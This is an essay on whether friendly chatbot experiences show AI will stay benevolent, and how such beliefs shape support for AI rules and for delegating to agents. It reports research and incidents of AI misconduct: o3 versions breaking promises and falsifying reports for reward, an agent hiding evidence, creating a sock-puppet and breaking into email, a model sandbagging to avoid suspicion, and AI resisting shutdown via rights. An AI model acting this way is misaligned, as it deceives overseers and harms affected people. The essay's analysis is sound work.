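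Developers sometimes build a new model by adjusting a copy of an older one or by training it on text that the older one wrote. Either way, the new model may pick up the older one's habits, but these are mostly habits that the older model had with all its users.

Familiarity has a related problem as evidence, because having information about a person doesn't give a model any reason to favour them. Cochinescu (2026), in *Love for Believable AI*, points out that a language model by default serves everyone with the same diligence. Memory features give the model more information about a user but don't make it put that user first. As Kirk and colleagues observe, recommendation systems also have a lot of information about people's lives online. Such information can be used to sell things to people as well as to help them, and few people would mistake it for loyalty.

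A developer could build a chatbot that plays favourites, and Cochinescu has done so. In this system every user gets a guaranteed minimum of attention. Users then compete for extras, such as longer replies and unprompted messages, and each user's share depends on a weight:

g = τ × (1 − e^(−d/12))

Here d is the number of conversation turns so far, and τ is a stored "trust" score between 0 and 1. Someone with 40 turns and a trust score of 0.8 has a weight of 0.77, while a newcomer with 4 turns and a score of 0.1 has a weight of 0.03.

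The trust score goes up when the user writes longer messages or mentions things they have already discussed with the chatbot. Kindness has no effect on it. Under this rule, someone who sent nothing but long insults would go from no trust to full trust in about 36 messages. A company could write a rule that rewarded courtesy instead, but the chatbot's loyalty would then depend on a rule the company could change at any time. Cochinescu does not claim that the system has feelings about anybody.

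### Whether polite prompts get better answers

If models responded to courtesy in kind, the effect should appear even without memory of earlier conversations, because the courtesy is in the prompt. Several researchers have tested this by asking models the same questions in different tones.

In a widely quoted result from *Mind Your Tone*, Dobariya and Kumar (2025) found that GPT-4o answered 80.8% of 50 multiple-choice questions correctly when they were worded very politely and 84.8% when they were worded very rudely, a difference of only two questions. When Dobariya and Kumar (2026) ran a 50-question test again for a longer paper with the same main title, the scores were almost equal, at 82.2% for very polite prompts and 82.6% for very rude ones.

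They also tried 570 questions from a standard test of general knowledge and added two extreme tones. The flattering prompts called the model the greatest human invention, and a typical threatening prompt began "If you don't get this question right, I will destroy you." The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over ten runs.

| Model | Flattering | Very polite | Neutral | Very rude | Threatening |
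|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.8 | 81.0 | 81.3 | 81.2 | 79.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.8 | 90.0 | 89.4 | 90.0 | 90.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 60.5 | 72.6 | 70.9 | 67.0 | 64.2 |
| GPT-5 nano | 78.1 | 80.3 | 82.4 | 78.0 | 71.2 |

Threats lowered the scores of three models and gave the fourth its best result. Flash Lite scored worst when the prompt praised it heavily, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that models perform better when treated kindly.

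Other tests have had equally mixed results. In *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o scored 88.6% with flattering prompts and 89.0% with rude ones. In *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (2025), very rude prompts did worse than neutral or very polite ones in 27 of 36 comparisons, and better in only 5. *Prompting Science Report 1* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) found that politeness sometimes helps and sometimes hurts, and that it is hard to predict which.

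Mehta, Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *No Universal Courtesy*, measured the quality of written replies rather than whether answers were correct. They collected 22,500 pairs of prompts and replies from five models in three languages, and varied how polite the earlier conversation had been. Polite prompts raised average quality by up to 11%, but the tone that worked best was courteous or direct in English, deferential in Hindi and assertive in Spanish.

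Politeness plausibly affects a model's answers because models imitate patterns in human writing. On a forum, a civil question tends to get a more careful answer than an abusive one, and the conventions of civility differ between languages. A model trained on such text could reproduce these patterns without feeling gratitude. So the British adults who told Ipsos that politeness makes a helpful answer more likely may sometimes be right. But what they have learned is about wording prompts, and it has no clear bearing on how AI will treat them later.

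### A model that cares and a model trained to please

In the argument from character, a chatbot's kind replies are evidence of its character, much as years of decency are evidence of a colleague's. The argument doesn't depend on the chatbot remembering the user or feeling grateful. The strength of the evidence depends on what else would produce the same replies.

Imagine two models. One cares about the people it talks to, and developers have trained the other only to please them. Suppose that each is kind in 99% of its chats. To weigh the two possibilities against each other, a user should multiply the odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a kind chat with the first model divided by its probability with the second:

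odds after a kind chat = odds before × (0.99 ÷ 0.99) = odds before × 1

Someone who starts out thinking that the two are equally likely should still think so after one kind chat, or after a thousand, because each chat multiplies the odds by 1.

This result holds only if the two rates are equal, because small differences add up over many chats. If the pleasing model were kind in only 98% of chats, a run of 100 kind ones would favour the caring model by nearly 3 to 1. But the difference could just as well go the other way. A model that cared about people would sometimes tell them things they didn't want to hear, and they might not count those chats as kind. If the caring model seemed kind in 97% of chats and the pleasing one in 99%, then 100 kind chats should cut a user's confidence that the model cares from 50% to about 11%.

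The usual training methods do little to distinguish a model that cares from one that aims for a high score. In reinforcement learning, developers reward behaviour that a grader scores highly. If both models behave the same way, the grader gives them the same score, so training does not favour the one that cares.

Paul Christiano, who developed the technique of training models on people's ratings of their answers, warned of its limits at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that Christiano and Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer who hosts the annual series, both regard the technique as a temporary fix because it rewards a model for getting a high score rather than for helping people. Hinton added that a system can produce answers people like without pursuing the goals they intended.

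### Models that side with their grader

Experimental evidence now supports this concern. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in one run of reinforcement learning. They tested how far each version was reward-seeking, meaning that it acted on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. A reward-seeking model and one that does what its developers intend act identically whenever the grader rewards what the developers want, so the researchers had to make the grader's rewards conflict with the developers' intentions.

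They did this by writing thousands of fictional memos, articles and transcripts to change the model's beliefs. They trained one copy of the model on documents in which OpenAI's grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while the company's leaders insist on honesty, and another copy on documents in which these preferences are reversed. The documents described only what the grader rewarded and what the leaders wanted, never how an AI had behaved, so the model had no example to copy.

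Both copies then faced a programming task. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, and it could finish the job only by breaking the promise. This is how often it did:

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

With further training, the model's honesty came to depend much more on what it thought would score well. Someone who had used only the late version in the right-hand column would have found it quite trustworthy. A second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, showed the same pattern.

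The researchers found a similar trend with trivial preferences, such as whether to write code with single or double quotation marks. As training went on, the model increasingly sided with the grader against users and developers. When the conflict was between users and the company's leaders, with no grader involved, its behaviour changed much less. So the later versions had not simply become more obedient to authority in general.

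A kept promise is much stronger evidence of honesty when honesty conflicts with what the model believes will score well. Suppose that an honest model would keep its promise 99% of the time whatever it believed about the grader. When the late version of o3 believed that honesty would score well, it kept its promise 91% of the time, so the honest model would be only 0.99 ÷ 0.91, or about 1.09, times as likely to keep it. When o3 believed the opposite, it kept its promise 13% of the time, and the ratio is 0.99 ÷ 0.13, or about 7.6. About 24 promises kept in the first situation would therefore be as much evidence as one kept in the second. People with AI companions mostly see the first situation, because the warm replies they like are usually also what the company rewards.

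The versions of o3 in this experiment had no safety training, so they were not the model that the public used. The trend comes from a single training run, and most of the tasks were short pieces of programming. Højmark and colleagues also note that a model may act on what satisfies users in ordinary chat, and consider graders only when the work resembles its training. The study therefore doesn't show that the chatbot on someone's phone is aiming for a high score, but it does show that good conduct can depend on a belief about what gets rewarded, and that observing the good conduct alone would not reveal this.

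### Five hundred good chats

A user might reply that they don't care why the chatbot behaves well, as long as it does. Suppose this user has had 500 chats, none of which did any harm. By a statistical shortcut called the rule of three, if n trials pass without a failure, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Here that is 3/500, or 0.6%. The rule works because, if each chat has a probability p of doing harm, the chance of 500 harmless chats in a row is (1 − p)^500, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.6%.

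A record of harmless chats is evidence that similar chats will usually go well, but it is weaker evidence than it may feel. The record is compatible with a rate as high as one harmful chat in every 200. Lowering that limit to one in a million would take three million harmless chats. The calculation also assumes that users notice harm when it happens, but someone may not connect a bad decision with the flattery that led to it months before.

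The bigger problem is that the limit covers only chats like those 500. For a situation the user has never seen, n is zero and the rule gives no limit. Discussing their day with a chatbot doesn't show a user what the same model would do if it were working alone and a person got in its way.

According to Field, Christiano described such a case from a safety evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute. An agent running on Claude posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software, while trying to complete a challenge. When a person who maintained the code became an obstacle, the agent hid the evidence of what it had done. It also created a second agent, which posed as an ordinary user and argued that the request was reasonable, and it broke into the maintainer's email. Many people were presumably having pleasant chats with Claude that week, and those chats would not have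 shown them that it could act this way as an agent.

Professional testers also have trouble with unfamiliar situations, even though they deliberately look for them. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports Christiano's remark that AI systems can notice when someone is testing them and change their behavior. Højmark and colleagues cite an example from Anthropic's account of its Claude Mythos model. The model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". If a model can manipulate its score in a test designed to catch it, a user who isn't testing anything has little chance of noticing similar behavior.

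People often infer someone's character from how they behave in one situation and expect it to hold in another. This is reasonable because someone who is considerate at dinner usually has the same motives at work. The inference is riskier with a chatbot, because the personas it adopts in different settings may share only the trained model. Some traits may well carry over, but a companion chatbot's tenderness could come mostly from its instructions.

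### Appeasement and the case for AI rights

Appeasement is harder to check because it is about AI that doesn't exist yet. Politeness takes so little effort that saying "thank you" may look like a sensible bet if there is even a small chance that a powerful AI will favour people who were polite to its predecessors.

Some people are polite to chatbots in case a future AI rewards them for it, but the same reasoning supports many other bets. A future AI might favour people who kept their messages short or never used chatbots. For politeness to help, the AI would need to have the old chats, match them to the right person, care how people treated earlier systems and believe their politeness was sincere. An AI that could read everyone's chats could presumably also read posts in which people say they are polite only in case of an uprising, which would give it reason to doubt their sincerity.

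Politeness also offers little protection against the kind of disaster Christiano has in mind. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his opening statement that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. He defines a takeover as a situation where AI systems pursue goals and "call the shots", and nobody, including the American president, could stop them. He puts the risk at "something like a coin flip" if companies develop AI as fast as they can. He thinks many people might die, either in the takeover itself or because people could no longer keep their environment habitable. An uninhabitable environment would kill people whether or not they had been polite to AI.

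Christiano's figure is one expert's judgment, but his point about training holds even if the figure is far too high. He does not think the problem is hopeless. In an interview (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*), he says he expects better graders to help for the next few generations of models, along with fixes for the ways models cheat those graders. But he does not think any single current approach has a better than even chance of keeping a superintelligence under control.

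*AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), by the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein, makes the strongest argument that people should treat AI well for their own safety. They argue that people are by default in a prisoner's dilemma with AI systems that can make long-term plans and have goals people don't share. Each side does better by disabling or destroying the other, whatever the other does, although both would do better by keeping the peace than if both attacked. Salib and Goldstein propose changing the payoffs by letting AI systems own property, make contracts and sue for damages. An AI with these rights could gain from trading with people for years, and would lose those gains if it attacked.

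As an illustration, suppose that an attack would bring an AI a single gain of 100, while trade would bring it 10 a year. If the AI values each year's gain at 95% of the previous year's, all future trade is worth 10 ÷ (1 − 0.95) = 200, so it gains more from peace. If trade brought only 4 a year, it would be worth 80, and the AI would gain more by attacking. The proposal's main weakness is that trade may become worth less than an attack, because people may have less and less to sell to an AI that can do nearly everything better than they can.

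The proposal resembles reciprocity, since AI would cooperate with people who cooperate with it. But the AI would cooperate because of what it stands to gain in future, and courts and legislatures would have to guarantee those gains, which one friendly user can't do. Salib and Goldstein also consider a right closer to ordinary kindness, the right not to suffer needless harm, and conclude that it would do little to make humans safer. An AI with this right might be better off but would still have the same reasons to attack.

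### Raising AI well

The argument from upbringing is the strongest, because models do learn from human writing and ratings. How people behave, including towards AI, could therefore affect what later models are like. To that extent, the bloggers who say they raised their AI to be good have a point. Researchers are also starting to measure how training forms a model's character. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a mathematical framework for working out which pressures in reinforcement learning make a trait more common.

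Learning from users doesn't always improve a model, however. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what went wrong with an April update to GPT-4o. The company had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It concluded that this and other changes had weakened the part of training that kept flattery in check. Users' approval had thus helped make the model more flattering. OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

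Developers also train character on purpose. *Claude's Character* (2024) describes how Anthropic did this for Claude 3. Anthropic's staff chose traits such as curiosity and open-mindedness. Claude wrote messages like those a user might send, produced several replies to each, and ranked the replies by how well they fitted the traits. Anthropic then used the rankings in further training, and its staff checked how each trait changed the model's behaviour. Claude generated all the training data, with no users involved.

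The argument from character is strongest if a company trains for honesty and concern for people in many settings, and the training works. A considerate reply in a chat then comes from the same source as considerate conduct elsewhere. A user would be right to trust the chatbot, but the grounds for that trust would be the training and the tests of whether it worked, and someone who had never used the chatbot would have the same grounds.

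Anthropic does not assume that its training has worked. The constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, which describes the values and behaviour it hopes Claude will have, asks Claude to prioritise not undermining human oversight of AI, even over its own ethical judgment. Anthropic's reason is that training is imperfect, so a version of Claude could have harmful values that no one intended.

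Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) announced changes, which took effect on November 12, to address abusive behaviour towards its models. According to CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model*, the ban applies only in extreme cases, when users are repeatedly cruel for no discernible purpose. People who think AI may have feelings or learn from abuse can reasonably welcome the rule, but it only sets a minimum standard of behaviour. Users earn no special treatment by being nicer than it requires.

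At the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, Hinton proposed building goodwill into advanced AI by giving it something like a mother's instinct to care for her child. The only case he could think of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother. At the lectures in Toronto, according to Field, he compared human supervision of a much more intelligent AI to asking a five-year-old to supervise "an extremely tough adult". The child is outmatched in both comparisons, but the adults differ in how much they care about the child.

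Of all these ideas, Hinton's proposal to give AI a maternal instinct comes closest to what people hope for when they expect AI to stay kind. But that kindness wouldn't depend on how people treat the AI in a chat, just as a baby doesn't have to earn its mother's care by behaving well. Developers would have to build in the instinct, make sure it covered everyone, and check that it survived as the AI became more capable. When Hinton made the proposal, he said he did not know how to do this technically.

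## How these beliefs bear on support for AI rules

Governments could require developers to test how their AI behaves when it works alone, or ban them from building some systems. A person who expects AI to stay kind without such rules has less reason to want them. But rapport with a chatbot may not turn people against regulation, and there are at least three plausible predictions about its effect.

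Rapport with a chatbot may make AI seem less threatening, so people see less need for rules. It may instead make people want rules that protect AI, such as legal rights or limits on when a company can retire a model. Or it may leave support for regulation mostly unchanged, because people who trust their chatbot still distrust the company behind it and want that company regulated.

One person can fit several of these predictions. For example, someone might want the law to stop OpenAI from retiring a model but oppose any slowdown in AI development. Survey results could show this person as for or against regulation, depending on which rules the questions cover.

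### Trust, fear and support for a slowdown

The best evidence that trust in AI goes along with weaker support for rules comes from the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. The Sentience Institute, a research group that studies attitudes to AI and animals, has run the survey in the United States since 2021. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analysed answers from 1,099 adults, collected between May and July 2023.

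The researchers measured trust in AI by asking people how much they trusted chatbots, large language models, robots and game-playing AI. They also asked about slowing AI development through public campaigns or regulation, and about banning AI smarter than humans, the data centres that could train it, and sentient AI, meaning AI that can feel.

The table shows how each attitude relates to support for these policies, after adjusting for age, gender, income, education, race, politics and how often people come across AI. The figures are in standard deviations, which measure how widely answers are spread. Someone one standard deviation above average in trust is more trusting than about five in six people.

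| Attitude | Slowing AI down | Banning advanced AI | Slowing down, allowing for perceived risk | Banning, allowing for perceived risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in AI | −0.37 | −0.39 | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.27 | −0.11 | −0.14 | No clear link |
| Trust in government | +0.23 | +0.20 | +0.16 | +0.12 |
| Perceived risk from AI | – | – | +0.49 | +0.59 |

When Bullock and colleagues compared people who saw equal risk in AI, the link between trust in AI and opposition to rules shrank by half or more. This would be expected if trust made people less afraid and therefore less keen on rules. But a single survey can't establish which came first. People who fear AI for some other reason, such as losing their job, might both trust chatbots less and want more rules.

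Trust in AI also differs from rapport, especially when the measure of trust includes game-playing programs. Manoli and colleagues measured something closer to rapport in their survey of ChatGPT and Replika users. They asked users which pair of circles best represented how connected they were to their chatbot. The researchers call this measure "similarity to user", but it sounds more like closeness.

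People who felt more connected to their chatbot found AI in general less threatening. The correlation was −0.25 among ChatGPT users and −0.32 among Replika users, after controlling for knowledge of AI, general attitudes to it and the tendency to anthropomorphize. Closeness is therefore associated with only about 6% and 10% of the remaining variation in perceived threat (the squares of the correlations). The researchers do not list age or how often people use the chatbot among their controls.

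The same survey partly tests the argument from character. ChatGPT users who thought their chatbot had a better sense of right and wrong also tended to find AI less threatening, with a correlation of −0.26. There was no such link among Replika users. Perhaps they are reassured by feeling close to their chatbot and not by what they think of its morals, though with 101 people in each group, the difference between the groups may be due to chance.

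Replika users were also less cautious about AI than ChatGPT users, with average scores of 3.1 and 3.9. The caution questions probably measured support for bans, since the example Manoli and colleagues give is support for "a global ban on developing sentient AI". The gap fits the prediction that rapport weakens support for rules. But the Replika users were also about seven years older on average, with less education and lower incomes, and they may have been less cautious before they downloaded the app.

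### AI that acts alone and AI that feels

A companion chatbot may tell its user that it feels happy or hurt, while an AI agent does a job unsupervised. Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026), in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, tested whether sentience and autonomy affect people differently. In four experiments, they gave a total of 2,702 Americans a description of Corion, a fictional office assistant.

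Some participants read that Corion was autonomous. When a cool breeze blew in, it turned itself on, stopped doing its assigned sums and read about wind instead. Others read that Corion was sentient and had felt intense pleasure at the breeze. In two of the experiments, some people read that it was both, and others that it was neither. Everyone then read that Corion's boss had blamed it for a mistake and made it work overtime. Finally, they answered questions about AI in general.

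Each description appeared in three of the four experiments:

| Attitude to AI in general | When Corion was autonomous | When Corion was sentient |
|---|---|---|
| AI may be harmful | Rose in all three | Rose in one, no clear change in two |
| AI deserves moral concern (at least one of two measures) | Rose in all three | Rose in all three |
| Support for banning advanced AI | No clear change in any | Rose in one, fell in one, no clear change in one |

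Overall, autonomy did more than sentience to make AI seem threatening, while sentience did more to make people care how others treat AI. The second difference was less consistent, as autonomy raised this moral concern slightly more in the experiments that tested each quality separately.

If companion chatbots mostly come across as sentient, people who use them may come to care more about AI without fearing it much more. That would support the prediction that rapport leads people to want protections for AI. But people who read that Corion could feel also thought it was more able to act for itself, which the researchers suspect is why sentience seemed threatening in one experiment. A user who comes to believe that a companion has real feelings might also start to wonder what it wants.

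People who thought AI was more harmful were more likely to support bans, with correlations between 0.45 and 0.58. Yet autonomy made AI seem more harmful without raising support for bans.

Autonomy probably had no detectable effect on support for bans because it didn't make AI seem much more harmful. In the largest experiment, with 1,451 people, it raised perceived harm by only about 0.11 standard deviations. Even if the 0.58 correlation between fear and support for bans were entirely due to fear causing support, support would rise by only about 0.06 standard deviations (0.11 × 0.58), which is too little for an experiment of this size to detect reliably. The null result is therefore weak evidence against the idea that reducing people's fear of AI would reduce their support for rules.

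Nobody in these experiments talked to Corion or spent a year getting on well with it. The month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues did give people a warm chatbot, which made them slightly more likely to believe that AI is conscious. None of the experiments described here gave people a warm chatbot for a month and then reported their views on regulation.

### Public support for bans and for AI rights

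Surveys of the general public suggest that people can care about AI and still want to ban some kinds of it. According to the Sentience Institute, 71% of Americans in 2023 agreed that sentient AI would deserve respect, 38% favoured legal rights for it, and 69% supported a ban on developing it. Many people must therefore believe that sentient AI would deserve respect and also support banning its development.

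Supporting a ban on sentient AI does not show that someone expects AI to behave badly. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, whose proposal for a moratorium helped inspire the questions about bans, was worried about creating machines that suffer. A person could therefore support a ban out of kindness to AI, fear of it, or both.

The most recent AIMS figures here come from late 2024, when 66% of a nationally representative sample supported a ban on sentient AI. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports this figure and gives earlier ones of 58% for 2021 and 62% for 2023. The 62% and the 69% for 2023 probably come from separate surveys, since AIMS ran two that year. Support has been high throughout, but the two 2023 figures differ by seven points, so it would be rash to describe the later results as a rise or a fall.

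In 2023, 20% of respondents believed that sentient AI already exists. In late 2024, 17% did, and another 38% were not sure. So these surveys show no sign that the spread of chatbots was persuading more people that AI can feel, though that may have changed since. *2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat, 2026) mentions a 2025 wave of the survey but gives no results.

A different survey found much less support for bans. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, questioned 825 American adults in May 2024 about AI that can perceive and feel. Only 31% agreed that governments should ban such systems, and 41% disagreed. Excluding those who took neither side, support would be 43%, still far below the AIMS figures. AIMS described the AI as "sentient", which may remind people more of villains in films than this survey's phrase, "subjective experience".

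Support for rules short of a ban was much stronger. In the same survey, 66% wanted governments to regulate these systems immediately, and 70% rejected the idea that governments should never regulate them. If people saw AI as less of a threat, a ban might therefore lose its majority support while most people still favoured some regulation.

Dreksler and colleagues also asked whether AI with subjective experience would behave more morally towards humanity than AI without it, and found no consensus. However, 59% thought such AI would be more dangerous, and only 14% disagreed. Most Americans apparently don't assume that an AI with feelings would be kinder. The survey didn't compare people who are close to a chatbot with everyone else, so it can't show whether companion users are more optimistic.

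Support for AI rules also depends on who is surveyed. Pauketat and colleagues put the AIMS questions to a second group of 1,510 Americans from Prolific, the website that also supplied participants for Global Dialogues and the Corion experiments. In this group, 57% supported a ban on sentient AI, compared with 66% in the first group. The Prolific group also perceived less risk from AI and felt less moral concern for it, even after the researchers allowed for age, education and other differences.

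Prolific's participants also knew AI better, with 64% having talked to a robot or AI, compared with 29% of the representative sample. The researchers' breakdown of the gap gives mixed evidence on whether familiarity makes AI less threatening. People who used AI or followed stories about it more often seem to have found it less threatening, but those who had had more kinds of experience with it, from chatting with an AI to seeing somebody abuse a robot, seem to have found it more so.

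### Rules that would protect a companion

Among heavy users, attachment to a chatbot goes along with wanting to protect AI. The Replika users whom Manoli and colleagues surveyed supported rights for AI more than ChatGPT users did (4.2 versus 3.3), and the gap was wider on whether people should treat AI morally (4.8 versus 3.5). About 28% of the Replika users believed that some AI is already sentient, compared with 9% of the ChatGPT users.

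In both groups, people who wanted rights for their own chatbot usually wanted them for all AI. The correlations were 0.72 for Replika users and 0.78 for ChatGPT users, the strongest in the survey. They were this high partly because the survey asked nearly the same question twice. One item read "No one should be able to turn off or kill" the chatbot, which it named, and another used the same wording for AIs in general.

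A right not to be switched off would conflict with much AI safety policy. If a model turns out to be dangerous, a regulator will want its owner to switch it off. A user who believes that nobody should be able to do that is asking for more regulation, but of a kind that would make AI harder to control.

In interviews, though, about half of the 30 participants saw AI rights mainly as a way to protect humans. One suggested "banning users who could use it for harm", and another thought that rights could protect people from the moral damage of abusing AI. Some would support rights if someone could prove that AI was conscious. Others favoured narrow protections, such as letting AI choose whom it talks to, or forbidding companies to erase its memories if that might alter its personality.

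People in romantic relationships with AI have a more immediate interest in rules, because a rule can change their partner. *The AI Amplifier Effect* (Pang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 30 of them from a Chinese-language online community. One woman, four months into her relationship, said she had once feared she would "lose him to the edicts of the platform". She was referring to controls by both companies and lawmakers, which she compared to an invisible hand that kept rewriting the terms of the couple's relationship.

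Her chatbot partner told her that nothing bad could happen to them, and she came to feel that their love was endless whatever changed. But a chatbot can't control whether its company alters or withdraws it, so she had little reason to rely on the reassurance. Her case also complicates the predictions, because she could dislike regulation for fear of losing him even if she still feared AI.

Such fears have some basis. Pang and colleagues report that Replika removed erotic roleplay without warning in February 2023. Moderators of its Reddit forum pinned suicide hotline numbers, and protests helped restore the feature for existing users. The campaign to save GPT-4o went similarly two years later. In both cases, users learned that enough protest could reverse a company's decision.

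Many controls that users dread are also meant to protect them. In 2024 a family in Florida sued Character.AI after their 14-year-old son, who had spent months in romantic chats with one of its personas, died by suicide. According to Pang and colleagues, cases like this sped up the introduction of parental controls and renewed debate about age limits, sexual roleplay and companies' duty of care. A rule that would have protected this boy could strike an adult user as an intrusion into a private relationship.

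Companion users may still support some rules. Pang and colleagues recommend that platforms provide continuity, so that people don't suddenly lose a partner. The people who campaigned for GPT-4o might well support a law requiring companies to give a year's notice before retiring a model. These interviews and campaign posts do not show whether they would also support a slowdown in AI development.

### Trusting the chatbot but not the company

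The prediction that rapport with a chatbot won't reduce support for AI rules is based on Global Dialogues, where participants trusted chatbots more than the companies that make them. The Collective Intelligence Project argues that this gap leaves democracies vulnerable, because people confide in systems controlled by companies they distrust. That is a good argument for regulation, but participants who trust chatbots and distrust the companies may not have drawn the same conclusion.

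The 2023 AIMS data allow a rough check. Take someone whose trust in AI is one standard deviation above average and whose trust in AI companies is one below, and who is otherwise typical. Using the estimates of Bullock and colleagues that don't allow for perceived risk, that person's support for slowing AI down would differ from the average by:

−0.37 + 0.27 = −0.10 standard deviations

Distrust of the companies almost cancels the effect of trusting the AI on support for a slowdown, much as predicted. For bans on advanced AI, most of the reluctance remains (−0.39 + 0.11 = −0.28). These sums only combine averages, since Bullock and colleagues did not separately study people who trust the AI but distrust the companies.

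There may be few people who trust AI but distrust AI companies. In the AIMS data, trust in AI and trust in AI companies had a correlation of 0.67, so people who trusted one tended to trust the other. This can be true even if average trust is higher for chatbots than for companies, as in Global Dialogues. Someone who grows fonder of a chatbot may also grow fonder of its maker, and both changes would reduce support for rules.

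People who distrust AI companies also need someone else to do the regulating. Among Americans with equal trust in AI and in AI companies, Bullock and colleagues found more support for rules from those who trusted government more. Without holding those two kinds of trust equal, trust in government had almost no correlation with support for a slowdown. Two of the three questions about government were about whether it has the power to regulate AI. Participants in Global Dialogues trusted elected officials less than chatbots. A user who thinks the company is greedy and the government is useless may decide that only the chatbot is on their side.

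Liking a chatbot doesn't stop people from seeing problems that rules could address. All 30 people whom Manoli and colleagues interviewed thought their chatbot was good for society, but more than half of the ChatGPT users and about a third of the Replika users also named harms, including unemployment, misinformation and the loss of human relationships.

### Children and lonely older people

Views on AI companionship depend heavily on who the companion is for. In Global Dialogues, the Collective Intelligence Project found that over 70% of participants wanted schools and parents to actively discourage children from forming emotional bonds with AI. Nearly nine in ten worried about children becoming emotionally dependent on it. When asked about a lonely older person, only 12.6% said the risks generally outweigh the benefits, and nearly a third said it depends entirely on the individual.

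Some people who use AI for emotional support evidently also want to discourage children from bonding with it. In the project's sample, 42.8% used AI for emotional support at least once a week, and 70% wanted to discourage children from bonding with it. If the same people answered both questions, at least 12.8% of participants (42.8% + 70% − 100%) were in both groups, which is about three in ten of the weekly users.

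These answers fall short of support for regulation, since parents and teachers can discourage something without a new law. Participants also objected to the emotional bond rather than to all use of AI by children, since more than 80% agreed that AI companions are valuable educational tools.

That objection doesn't depend on thinking that AI will turn against people. Someone could be sure that chatbots will always be kind and still not want a child to rely on one, because that kindness may make it easier for the child to become dependent. A belief in benevolent AI may matter much less to support for such rules than to support for a ban on AI smarter than humans, where the danger is that the AI itself will do harm.

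## How these beliefs bear on handing decisions to AI agents

Someone who expects AI to stay kind has less reason to check what it does. In an ordinary chat this does little harm, because the chatbot only produces text and the user decides what to do with it. An agent is an AI system that takes actions itself, such as sending an email or paying for something, so a user who doesn't check may learn of a mistake too late to stop it.

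### Advice and delegation

Suppose a tenant wants to complain to their landlord about a broken boiler. If they ask a chatbot for advice, it drafts a letter, and they read it and take out a threat to stop paying rent before sending it. If they delegate, meaning they let the AI decide or act on their behalf, an agent using the same model could write the same letter and send it from their account with the threat included.

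Agents also face situations that rarely come up in a chat, such as reading emails from strangers, which may contain instructions meant for the agent, or working unsupervised for a long time. People can therefore have years of practice with chatbots and almost none with agents. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) studied 20 students, all of whom had used ChatGPT. Twelve had tried some tool that acts for its user, mostly only a few times. None had used OpenClaw, the agent in the study, which can send emails, write files and run commands by itself.

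Trust from chatting may carry over to an agent because companies often offer the two in the same app, with the same memory. OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* says its agent "starts with context from ChatGPT memory". Someone who trusts ChatGPT because they feel it knows them may see no need to test the agent before relying on it. One respondent to a survey by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center says AI is like a friend and helps them write emails, fix their resume and apply for jobs. They do not say they would let it send applications they haven't read, but it would be a small step from this kind of help to letting an agent do so.

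Participants in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) distinguished between handing over work and handing over authority. They judged separately how much an AI should do, how closely people should stay involved and who should make the important decisions. Their answers partly reflected trust and money, but also how much they valued taking part, so a person could trust an agent completely and still want to plan their own holiday.

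### Dots and Muse

Consumer AI agents spread quickly in the autumn of 2026. Meta launched Muse in September, and *Introducing Muse* (Meta, 2026) describes it as a personal agent that "proactively helps people meet their goals". *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it can book, buy and negotiate for its user. More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up accounts in a month and a half, according to *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (CNA, 2026). That figure does not measure how many of them let Muse spend money.

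OpenAI's agents, called Dots, also arrived in September, at first only for people paying $100 a month. On December 2 OpenAI opened them to $20 subscribers and to users in Britain and much of Europe. Forlini (2026) writes in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* that they can browse the web, send emails and make purchases, depending on which accounts the user connects. In an example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a Dot finds that a TV the user bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper, and starts a refund request once the user approves.

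For now, purchases require a similar check. In November OpenAI launched a digital wallet for its Dots agents, initially for $100 subscribers in the United States. The user reviews the items and the total, picks a card and approves the purchase with a face or fingerprint scan. But *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026) reports that the goal is for agents to have more control eventually. Each approval that OpenAI removes will make users' safety depend more on whether they are right to trust the agent.

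### What people already bring to chatbots

Many people already consult chatbots about serious decisions. Of the companion users in the Elon survey, 41% had used AI to explore major financial questions, such as investments or big purchases, 30% had explored legal matters and 11% had explored how to vote. The results from the Imagining the Digital Future Center vary a great deal with how often people use AI:

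| | All companion users | Daily | Weekly or monthly | Less often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explored finances with AI | 41% | 57% | 35% | 11% |
| Explored legal matters | 30% | 47% | 22% | 11% |
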